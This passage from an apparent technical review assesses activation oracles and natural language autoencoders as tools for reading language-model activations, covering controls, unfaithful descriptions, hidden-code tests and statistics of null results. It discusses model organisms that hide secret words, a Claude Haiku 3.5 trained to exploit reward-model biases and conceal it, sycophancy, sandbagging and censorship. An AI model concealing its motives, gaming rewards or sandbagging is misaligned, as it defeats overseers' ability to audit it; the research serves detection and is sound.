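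In a second test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem from activations at the tokens just before the model's reply. It kept giving 10 and 12, whatever the problem. On long calculations, this could be because the model hadn't yet computed the answer at the middle layer, where the activations came from, but the oracle did no better on 1 + 1. Jakkli and colleagues add that the oracle may have ranked the correct number highly without giving it as its answer, but they didn't check this.

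The sycophancy test used prompts on which Qwen3-32B reliably changed its answer after a hint about the user's preference, without mentioning the user in its reasoning. Given the full response, the oracle separated ten sycophantic responses from ten ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but it was scored on its own training examples, so its performance on new examples is probably lower. Ten responses of each kind are too few to tell whether the oracle detects sycophancy moderately well or not at all.

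### Edited reasoning

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and go back over a step. Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 such moments and asked the oracle what the model was uncertain about or what alternatives it was considering. About 10% of the answers were specific and correct. When they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

To see what the oracle was using, the researchers took 15 cases and edited the reasoning before the point where the model turned back, leaving the tokens they read from unchanged. In one case, the model had checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and in the edited version it checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed from mentioning algebraic identities to mentioning accuracy "beyond the last digit". But the words "units digit" came immediately before the tokens the researchers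 read from.

The same was true of all eight cases in which the oracle updated correctly, because each answer repeated a keyword from just before the tokens. In five other cases the answer stayed the same, and in two it changed to something wrong. The oracle received no text from the reasoning, so the eight successes show that it used the activations, but it may have used them only to recover text.

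Oracles can also answer from their own knowledge. Qwen3 models contain information about political events that they misdescribe or refuse to discuss, and Jakkli and colleagues hoped that an oracle would reveal the withheld information. They tested three questions on each of three topics, and the oracle detected censorship in five of the nine cases with activations and in seven without them. The oracle began as a copy of Qwen3, so its weights contained the same facts, and its extra training seems to have loosened the restrictions on mentioning them. Nine cases are too few to show that activations make the answers worse, but there is no sign that they help.

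### What the oracles did detect

The same study found some real successes. The researchers steered a model with a vector for "pirate", weakly enough that its text barely changed. A language model that read the text detected nothing, but the oracle described the steered model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". Text inversion can't explain this, because the text contained no pirates. But the oracle may have been reading the added vector directly, which is easier than detecting a state the model produced itself.

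The oracle picked the right reason for a change of course from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few tokens. With 15 questions, that is ten correct answers against seven. The oracle was also better than the language model at predicting neighbouring tokens, the task it had trained on most, and especially at predicting earlier ones.

The best defence of activation oracles is that they can recover information that the input text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with the secret-word game, using 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that each had a different word. They gave each model the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and passed the activations to an oracle trained only on the original Gemma. The prompt doesn't contain the word, and the oracle couldn't have learned it during training. It still named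 the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

Their biographies of invented people were a version of the shuffled dataset. "Ahmed Hassan", for instance, had his country changed from Egypt to Italy, so guessing from the name would not have helped. The oracles scored about 14% for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The target models themselves answered open questions about these people correctly more than 80% of the time, but were right on only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, which is close to chance. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly.

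Neither result is easy to explain by text inversion or by the oracle's own knowledge, but a fine-tuned model may not be a fair test. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow topic strongly biases a model's activations, enough for simple tools to identify the topic. This bias is much like a steering vector, and the pirate experiment suggests that oracles detect steering vectors well. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit the bias by making ordinary conversations 90% of the fine-tuning data for the secret-word models. They also acknowledge that realistic training changes a model in more ways than these narrow examples do.

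### Training against text inversion

If the questions in the training data reward text inversion, better questions might discourage it. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) replaced the LatentQA questions in the original training mixture. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to split a piece of the target model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. An oracle that only recovers the text of the first part should often fail on these questions.

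Bauer and colleagues measured the effect with AObench, their set of tests for activation oracles, including tests for secret words, sycophancy, missing information and vagueness. The overall score is adjusted so that chance performance scores zero. Replacing the questions raised it from 0.244 to 0.310. The full recipe reached 0.435 by also training on the target model's own reasoning, supplying activations from five neighbouring layers and injecting them more strongly. Answers became less vague, and a combined score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 69% to 85%. However, they describe the gains in capability as marginal and warn that the judge models are noisy.

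One AObench test resembles the comparison between conditions A and C. It supplies activations for identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether the oracle gives meaningfully different answers. Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on this test. But different answers aren't necessarily correct, and the edited reasoning showed that an oracle can change its answer by recovering different words from earlier in the text.

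The oracle also does better with more activations. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a smaller Qwen3 model was about to backtrack, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the final token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It matched a copy of the model that had the full text when given about 20 activations, and outperformed it when given 50. Jakkli and colleagues had supplied activations from only a few tokens, so their result on backtracking may underestimate what the oracle can do. More activations also give the oracle more text to recover, but text inversion alone doesn't easily explain why it outperformed a copy that already had all of the text.

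As a more demanding baseline, Bauer and colleagues also trained a second model on the same questions as the oracle, but gave it the text instead of the activations. Since the oracle is a copy of the target model, this text-only version could in principle compute the same activations from the text. It performed about as well as the oracle in one early run, which they consider too uncertain to be strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles would offer no advantage for monitoring a model whose text is available. They could still show what a particular activation contains, or help to audit a model whose weights differ from the oracle's.

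*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and makes text inversion an explicit step. One model rebuilds the source text from a single activation without seeing any question, and a second model then answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. A researcher can read the rebuilt text to see whether a wrong answer came from the first model or the second. After further training that rewarded useful reconstructions, the method answered 61% of questions about short texts correctly on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 42% for an activation oracle and 49% for the best earlier method.

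This makes errors easier to trace, but the questions are all about the source text, so a high score can't show that the method reveals anything else. The extra training also raised the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats, from under 1% to 28%.

### How the question affects the answer

The wording of a question can change an oracle's score even when the activations stay the same. Changing "Is this sycophantic?" to "Is this response somewhat sycophantic?" can move accuracy by around 20 percentage points. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to almost everything. On one sycophancy task, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance, but its AUROC was 0.83 when they ranked the cases by its score for "Yes" relative to "No". That relative score was higher in the sycophantic cases, but rarely high enough for the oracle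 to answer "Yes".

They suggest that this explains most of the earlier failure on sycophancy. But Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUROC, so the explanation works only if they calculated it from the final answers rather than the probabilities. The two studies also used different sets of responses.

The order of the options can also bias the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the target model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then asks again with the two words swapped. It averages the difference between the two words' scores across both orders, which reduces the effect of any preference for the option mentioned last.

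Sampling several answers to the same question helps filter out unstable guesses. In one of Bauer and colleagues' tests on the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases were left. Agreement doesn't filter out habitual answers, though, because an oracle that gives "10" for every sum will give the same answer in every sample.

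### Controls for a verbaliser

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the Qwen3 study, recommends that tests of oracles always include a run without activations and tasks on which text inversion can't help. This recommendation and the experiments by Li and colleagues suggest four controls.

| Control | What the researcher does | What she learns if the score stays high |
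|---|---|---|
| No activation | Asks the same question without injecting anything | The question and the verbaliser's own knowledge are enough |
| Swapped activation | Injects the activation from a different case | The answers don't depend on the right activation |
| Text only | Gives a reader the text that the target model read | Text inversion could explain the score |
| Fact only the target knows | Asks about something absent from the text and from the verbaliser's training | The verbaliser is getting information about the target from the activations |

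Suppose a verbaliser names the maker of a product correctly in 64 of 100 cases. It gets 3 right with no activation and 5 with swapped activations, so its answers clearly depend on the activations. But a language model given the text also gets 64 right, so the verbaliser could be recovering the product's name from the activation and adding the company from its own knowledge. Removing or swapping the activations can't detect this, because recovering the text (text inversion) also requires the right activation.

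An oracle's training includes few or no prompts without activations, so its score on the empty run may fall because the input is unfamiliar. A swapped activation avoids this problem because it looks like any other input. The researcher can randomly reassign the activations many times, as she would shuffle labels for a probe, and score the answers each time. These scores give a chance baseline that accounts for the verbaliser's tendency to give certain answers. A stricter swap takes activations from the same tokens in a different context, as in conditions A and C, so the tokens themselves can't explain a change in the answer. The earlier text still differs, so she should also check whether a correct new answer merely repeats a nearby word.

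The text-only reader has to meet the same standards as one used to check a probe. If it matches the verbaliser's score, that score is not evidence that the activations contain privileged information, though they may still contain more usable information, meaning the answer is easier to extract from them.

The last control needs the most preparation. The usual method is to fine-tune the target model on invented facts, though Li and colleagues suggest that facts from after the verbaliser's training cut-off would work too. The researcher should first check that the target reliably answers several kinds of question about the facts, and that the verbaliser can't answer the same questions without activations. She should also run a probe on the activations she plans to use. If the probe finds a fact that the verbaliser misses, the verbaliser is probably at fault, since Bersia and Gaintseva found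 that oracles can miss a concept that is still present in the activations. If neither finds it, the fact may not be in those activations.

She can then do the reverse and teach the facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. If the verbaliser reports only what the target represents, it should do no better with the right person's activations than with activations swapped in from other people. If it does better, it is recovering the names from the activations and answering from its own knowledge.

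## Does accurate reconstruction show that a description is true?

Activation oracles train on questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a free description of an activation, and there is no known correct description to compare it against. The NLA instead trains on how accurately a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. This score rises during training, but a high score does not show that the description is true.

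### How an NLA learns

The verbaliser and the second model, called the reconstructor, both start as copies of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompt the verbaliser to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and they replace its usual embedding with the activation, rescaled by a constant. The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one under study, and its only input is the description. A learned linear map with an offset then turns the reconstructor's activation at the final token into an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the original activation $h$.

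Untrained copies do this badly. The verbaliser wrote nonsense at first because a language model has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore began with a "warm start". They cut texts off at random points, saved the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" there. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses. The researchers then fine-tuned the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

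Reinforcement learning follows. The verbaliser writes several descriptions $z$ of the same activation, and each earns the reward

$$r(h, z) = -\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$$

Training makes descriptions with above-average rewards more likely. It also adjusts the reconstructor so that its estimates are closer to the real activations. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from the text it learned to write in the warm start.

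The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If the activations have a mean squared distance of 0.50 from $\bar{h}$ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. All vectors have length 1 in this calculation, so the score doesn't reflect any information in an activation's length.

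### Why the reward does not require true sentences

A description affects the reward only through the vector that the reconstructor builds from it. Suppose the verbaliser writes "cat" whenever the text is about dogs and "dog" whenever it is about cats. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it rebuilds every activation as accurately as it would from true descriptions.

The same argument works for any reversible rewriting $g$ of the descriptions. If the verbaliser $V$ becomes $g(V)$ and the reconstructor $R$ first undoes the rewriting, every rebuilt vector stays the same:

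$$R\big(g^{-1}(g(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h))$$

The two versions have the same reconstruction error, even if $g$ makes every true sentence false. The warm start and the penalty do favour the version whose text is more like Claude's summaries, but they do so whether or not those summaries were true.

A true and informative sentence can also earn nothing. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that for vectors of length 1, the lowest average error possible with a description $z$ is

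$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that receive that description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the description correctly narrows this to "east or west". East and west average to zero, so the lowest error is 2, exactly as it would be with no description.

Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing it correctly. Denamganaï tested this distinction on one released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor to compare descriptions. For each of 40 conversations, the first test compared the NLA's description with descriptions from eight other conversations. The right description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. The next test compared the right description with copies in which one claim had been changed to something absent from the conversation. Against 35 of these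 copies, the unedited description gave the closer reconstruction 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

That is only about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. The test also treated the NLA's own description as true, although some of its claims may be false, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims. But the test compared the reconstructor's output with the real activation, an advantage that no human reader has.

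An independent version of the method, posted online in March 2026, had the same strengths and faults. Its descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations were specific enough to pick the right one out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. But for a story in which Alice gives away apples, one described Sarah giving away marbles. The descriptions also left out information that the activations contained. For calculations with two-digit answers, a linear probe could always recover the answer's first digit from the activation, but the descriptions contained that digit about half the time and never gave the exact answer.

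### Starting from false statements

An experiment posted online in July 2026 tested how much the content of the warm start matters. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with the released code, using a fifth of the usual documents, and changed Claude's instructions. For one NLA, they asked Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write related but entirely false statements. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

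The researchers then ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions into claims and scored each from 0 to 1 for how accurately it described the text. The researchers call accurate claims "plausible" instead of "true" because nobody could check them against the model's computation.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
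| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but 99.3% of the false-start NLA's claims were still implausible. The training also improved the ordinary NLA's reconstruction but made its claims less plausible.

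Part of the explanation may be that the reconstructor gets most of its information from a few true words. Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. In a side experiment, an NLA that began with only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary summaries, which describes the final token, still reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn, as in the example of swapped cats and dogs.

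The judge may have been too strict, since the researchers' example from the false-start NLA gets the final token right. The tenfold difference between the two NLAs is therefore more informative than either percentage. The experiment also covers only one small, fairly old model.

Training removed some kinds of false text. The researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, and it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 of about 780 training steps. A sentence that never changes uses up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. When they had Claude work a love of Carthage into its summaries, the share of descriptions mentioning the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. This suggests that training removes statements that don't help reconstruction, but false statements that do help can remain.

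Nobody would choose a false warm start for a real audit, but a subtler mistake is possible, such as Claude's summaries regularly attributing plans to a model that has none. A good reconstruction score wouldn't reveal this mistake.

### Which claims are more reliable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 by running it on ordinary text and having Claude Haiku 4.5 compare each verifiable claim in its descriptions with that text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly constant through training.

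Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. The paper on the false-start experiment reports that this NLA's accuracy was 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Its FVE was 0.61, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B NLA, yet its claims were far more accurate. The two NLAs were tested with different judges and texts, but the gap in accuracy is large.

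Claims that recurred across the last ten tokens of a text were also more often true, but a verbaliser can repeat a habitual error at every token.

The team also deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated false one. These differences were noisy within individual transcripts, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

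Further training didn't make false claims rarer in the Claude NLAs, although it might be expected to if true claims help reconstruction more. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support generally rose as reconstruction improved, as did the number of writing faults. In the four released open-model NLAs, the share of such claims was between 76% and 93%.

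The same descriptions became more informative. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked a language model a question about one text, such as who lent the book, and compared the probability it gave to the right answer after reading that text's description with the probability after reading the other's. The gap widened substantially early in training. A description can evidently help a reader answer a question correctly even when most of its claims are unsupported.

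In one of their examples, the source text gives the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly conveys that the text is about someone's real name, but gives the wrong names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

These checks all test claims about the input text, not what the NLA reports about the model's plans, beliefs or intentions. The rate of false claims in those reports could be higher or lower. Lek and colleagues' measure can even penalise a correct report of a plan. If a description mentions "rabbit" before the word appears in the couplet, a judge who sees only the first line will find no support for it.

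### Tests for hidden codes

The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a code that human readers don't notice, for example by using word order or punctuation to carry information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow during training. Denamganaï found a similar result on a released NLA by having an uninvolved model rewrite the descriptions. This changed the rebuilt vector by only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description.

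These results are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. They can't exclude a code that depends on meaning, because a translator who reads "cat" in a description will write "chat" even if the text being described was about a dog. A code that substituted one false fact for another would pass all of these tests.

Compressing the description into two or three sentences also caused a large drop, as did rewriting it to remove contradictions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count either drop as clear evidence of a code, since both rewrites remove information. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so the second drop suggests that some false claims had been improving the reconstruction.

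An online post from 2026 reports similar evidence. Its author trained an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B and found that about 90% of the specific claims in its descriptions had no support in the input. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219, while changing the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. The gap was larger on the public NLAs. The details therefore mattered a lot to reconstruction, although most of them were false. The experiment doesn't separate the few true details from the rest, so it is compatible with the finding that deleting a true claim usually harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

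*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) suggests a further check by distinguishing between a description's score with the NLA's own reconstructor and its score with an independent one. If a description works only with the reconstructor trained alongside the verbaliser, the verbaliser and reconstructor probably rely on a shared convention. The paper also judges faithfulness claim by claim, so that a whole paragraph doesn't get credit for one true sentence.

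### Words that appear whatever the activation contains

A verbaliser can also be right by habit. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, caught this while testing whether NLAs can describe what fine-tuning has changed. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt, subtracted one activation from the other at the same token $p$, and gave the difference to an NLA trained on the original model:

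$$\Delta_p = h_p^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_p^{\text{original}}$$

The fine-tuned models played the secret-word game, with 20 words for each of four original models. The neutral prompts never mentioned the words, but the descriptions named the right word for most of the models.

To see whether these successes were specific, the researchers made a table with a row for each fine-tuned model and a column for each secret word. The diagonal cells show how often the NLA named the model's own word, and the other cells show false positives. Most false positives were rare. But with Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of cases where the secret word was something else, and "song" was also a common false positive.

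A case counted if any of four sampled descriptions contained the word. If the samples were independent, a rate of 12% per description would give about 40% of cases, since $1 - 0.88^4 \approx 0.40$. An auditor who looked only at the model hiding "book" would have seen one of the NLA's best results. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing descriptions with those for other fine-tuned models before interpreting them.

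The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so an auditor doesn't need to design a prompt that reveals the secret. But because these tokens precede the prompt, their activations are identical for all 20 prompts. Twenty successes there are repeated readings of one vector, which is weaker evidence than 20 independent successes.

Reconstruction accuracy was a poor guide to which NLA would name the secret words. On neutral prompts, the Gemma-3-12B NLA reconstructed the fine-tuned models' activations slightly better than the original model's, but it was the worst of the four at naming the words. The Llama-3.3-70B NLA lost the most accuracy on the fine-tuned models but named more words than the Gemma NLA. FVE here measures the reconstruction of whole activations, while the words came from descriptions of differences, so a higher FVE need not mean that an NLA names more words.

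### Rewarding supported claims

If the reward doesn't depend on whether a description is true, an obvious remedy is to add a term that does. The Qwen 3.6-27B post adds a factuality reward, which is the share of names, numbers and similar details in a description that also occur in the source text. A description that mentions "Jake" and "17" scores 0.5 if only "Jake" is in the source.

Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 0.12 to 0.42, while FVE rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419. Ten language-model judges preferred the new descriptions 83.6% of the time. They had shown no clear preference between descriptions from before and after the ordinary reinforcement learning. On this model, the NLA's claims about the text could therefore become more accurate without reducing reconstruction accuracy.

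The reward has serious limits, and so far the result comes from one model. More than half of the details still didn't appear in the source. Matching names doesn't make a sentence true, since "Jake sued Ann" and "Ann sued Jake" get the same score. A verbaliser could also raise its score by copying more of the input, so the reward would encourage text inversion.

A larger problem is that the reward discourages the very reports auditors want from an NLA. In the language-switching case, the early mentions of Russian were valuable because the user hadn't written in Russian. A string-matching reward would count "Russian" as an unsupported detail if the word was absent from the transcript. Lek and colleagues avoid supervision from the source text because it would similarly push descriptions away from information that only the activations provide.

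They change the reconstruction task instead. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. In the compass example, the noisy copy might point between north and east. The description "east or west" is then enough for the reconstructor to recover east, so a true but partial description can earn a reward.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
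|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions, but most claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues warn that differences in how they ran the models limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the new reward.

Rewarding a particular correct answer is also risky. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training the Qwen2.5-7B NLA with a bonus for naming the secret word. On seven words it hadn't trained on, the rate of correct mentions rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, and most false-positive rates stayed below 2%. With half the bonus, the NLA instead learned to describe a game of concealment at almost every token, whatever the activation contained.

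### What the auditing result validates

The best evidence that NLAs are useful comes from an audit of the reward-exploiting Claude Haiku 3.5, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already knew what the model had been trained to conceal. The invented Oxford study in its training data listed 52 biases of reward models. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this.

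An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model by talking to it and using tools. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models. When the agent had no access to the training data, an NLA raised its success rate from under 3% to between 12% and 15%. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, ran the NLA over the response and found text that described the habit as a known bias of reward models.

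The NLA's advantage depended on what else the agent could use. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, often found the study almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help them. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already seen to the motive behind it.

This result shows that the NLA works as a source of leads. An agent can succeed despite many false details if one description suggests the right idea and the agent can test that idea on the model. The success rate doesn't measure how many of the NLA's sentences were true, or how often a false one led the agent to investigate the wrong motive. The result also comes from one artificial case, which Anthropic calls a toy model of misalignment, and the researchers knew from earlier work which layer to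 use.

The scoring may have helped the NLA somewhat. Another language model graded the agents' reports, and the researchers had added a rule that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, because earlier rules undervalued it. An agent with an NLA could therefore win partly by quoting NLA text about reward-model bias. The researchers knew what the model had learned, so they could tell that the quoted text was right about the motive, but this doesn't show that the text came from the activation.

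That matters because the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model. Its general training data didn't include the documents about the Oxford study, but its initial weights contained what the model had learned from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out this latent knowledge. An auditor who wants to know what a model has learned can use that knowledge whether it came from the activation or from the copied weights, but a claim about what the model was representing while it wrote a recipe depends on the knowledge having come from the activation.

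Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5, given the same prompts, would help show whether the mentions of reward-model bias come from the NLA's own weights or from the misaligned model's activations. If the text still mentioned the bias as often, the NLA's weights would be the likely source. If the mentions mostly disappeared, they would depend on something in the misaligned model's activations, though the NLA might still be adding information about the study from its own weights.

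The advantage may also depend on the kind of misalignment. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared methods on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. A language-model agent used each method's output to work out what the fine-tuning had changed. On a scale of 1 to 5, its answers averaged 2.67 with the NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with a simpler method that combines several readings of the activation difference. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80.

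The NLA's descriptions usually opened with a label for genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The agent mistook these recurring labels, which are typical of the summaries used in the warm start, for the main finding. This is partly why it missed the misbehaviour even when the descriptions contained clues to it.

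## What does a null result show?

A test gives a null result when it shows no effect beyond its baseline. A negative result is evidence that a stated hypothesis is false or that a method fails at a stated task. If a probe for sandbagging scores 0.51, that is a null result. Whether it is also a negative result depends on what else could have produced the score.

| Explanation | Observation that would single it out |
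|---|---|
| The activations hold no signal | The procedure finds planted signals of the smallest size that matters, but stays near chance on the real labels at every plausible layer and token and with several kinds of probe |
| The signal is at another layer or token | The same kind of probe, with the same labels, succeeds there on new data |
| The signal has a form the probe can't read | A more flexible probe succeeds on the same activations and fails on shuffled labels |
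| The verbaliser can't express it | A probe finds the signal in the activations that the verbaliser received, or the verbaliser picks the right answer from a list |
| The labels are wrong | The score rises when she corrects the labels and changes nothing else |
| There is too little data | The interval around the score is wide and narrows onto a real effect as she adds cases |

Only the first explanation says that the model lacks the information, and no single observation can establish it. She has to exclude the others.

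The choice of layer alone can produce a null result. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* tested an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B on the secret-word game, with 20 possible words. The oracle named the right word 41% of the time when given activations from three quarters of the way up the target model, but only 6% of the time, about the rate of guessing, when the activations came from halfway up.

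A linear probe can also miss a signal completely because of its form. Suppose a model stores the number of a sentence's noun as $x$ and the number of its verb as $y$, with +1 for singular and −1 for plural. "The dog sleeps" and "The dogs sleep" are grammatical because $x$ and $y$ match. A linear probe computes

$$s = w_1 x + w_2 y + b$$

The two grammatical sentences score $b \pm (w_1 + w_2)$, and the two ungrammatical ones score $b \pm (w_1 - w_2)$. Both pairs are centred on $b$, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. A probe that can multiply $x$ by $y$ gets an AUROC of 1. But in this example the probe does the multiplying, so its success shows that the model stores both numbers, not that the model computes whether they agree.

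Wrong labels pull a score towards chance by a predictable amount. If a random share $e$ of the labels in each class is wrong, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (1 - 2e)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With 30% of the labels wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.62. Unreliable measurements weaken correlations similarly (attenuation). Labels that correctly describe the text can still be wrong about the model, for example if a model organism gives wrong answers without representing any intention to fail. Relabelling a sample by hand won't reveal that mistake. The researcher needs separate evidence about the model, such as a check that it can answer the same questions when it has no reason to fail.

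### How much does a score near chance rule out?

A confidence interval shows whether a study had enough data to say much. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For an AUROC of $A$, from $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative cases, a common approximation to the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+ - 1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A} - A^2\right) + (n_- - 1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A} - A^2\right)}{n_+\, n_-}}$$

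and the interval is $A \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$.

The sycophancy test in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* gave an AUROC of 0.60 from ten responses of each kind. Treating the responses as independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24 + 0.62 + 0.81}{100}} \approx 0.129$$

so the interval runs from 0.35 to 0.85. That includes 0.5, which would mean the oracle detects nothing, and 0.8, which would make it a fairly good detector. The same score from more cases would say much more.

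| Cases of each kind | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.60 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

With 200 cases of each kind, the researcher can rule out both chance and a strong signal. The width of the confidence interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so she needs about four times as many to halve it.

These figures assume independent cases, and a large dataset may contain few of them. Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* used a sycophancy dataset with 10,000 rows but only 32 distinct claims, each repeated with different personas. An interval that treated those rows as 10,000 independent cases would be far too narrow.

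### Testing for the absence of an effect

A small enough study can fail to reject chance even when a probe detects a real signal, so that failure alone is not evidence for chance. An equivalence test instead starts from the hypothesis that the effect is large enough to matter, and checks whether the data reject it. Before seeing the scores, the researcher decides which effects would be too small to matter. Suppose she has no use for a detector with an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.60. (Values well below 0.5 also count as a signal, because she could reverse the output.) She then tests two hypotheses, that the true AUROC is at least 0.60 and that it is at most 0.40. If she can reject both at the 5% level, she can claim that any signal this probe detects is negligible by her standard.

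In practice, she checks whether the whole 90% interval lies between 0.40 and 0.60. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail. Suppose her probe scores 0.52. With ten cases of each kind, the interval runs from 0.30 to 0.74, so the test fails and the score is uninformative. With 200 of each, it runs from 0.47 to 0.57, so the test succeeds and the same score is evidence of absence.

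If there is no signal at all, she needs about 143 cases of each kind for an 80% chance of passing. Narrowing the range to 0.45–0.55 raises that to about 570. If she chooses the range after seeing the result, as she may be tempted to do, almost any null result can pass.

Passing the test shows something only about this probe at this layer and token. The linear probe for grammatical agreement would pass easily with enough sentences, even though the activations contain everything needed to tell the sentences apart.

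### Planting a signal

A positive control is a case that the researcher knows contains the effect. For a sandbagging probe, this could be a model that writes out its plan to fail. If the probe scores at chance on that model too, a null result on a model that states no such plan is not evidence about whether that model is sandbagging.

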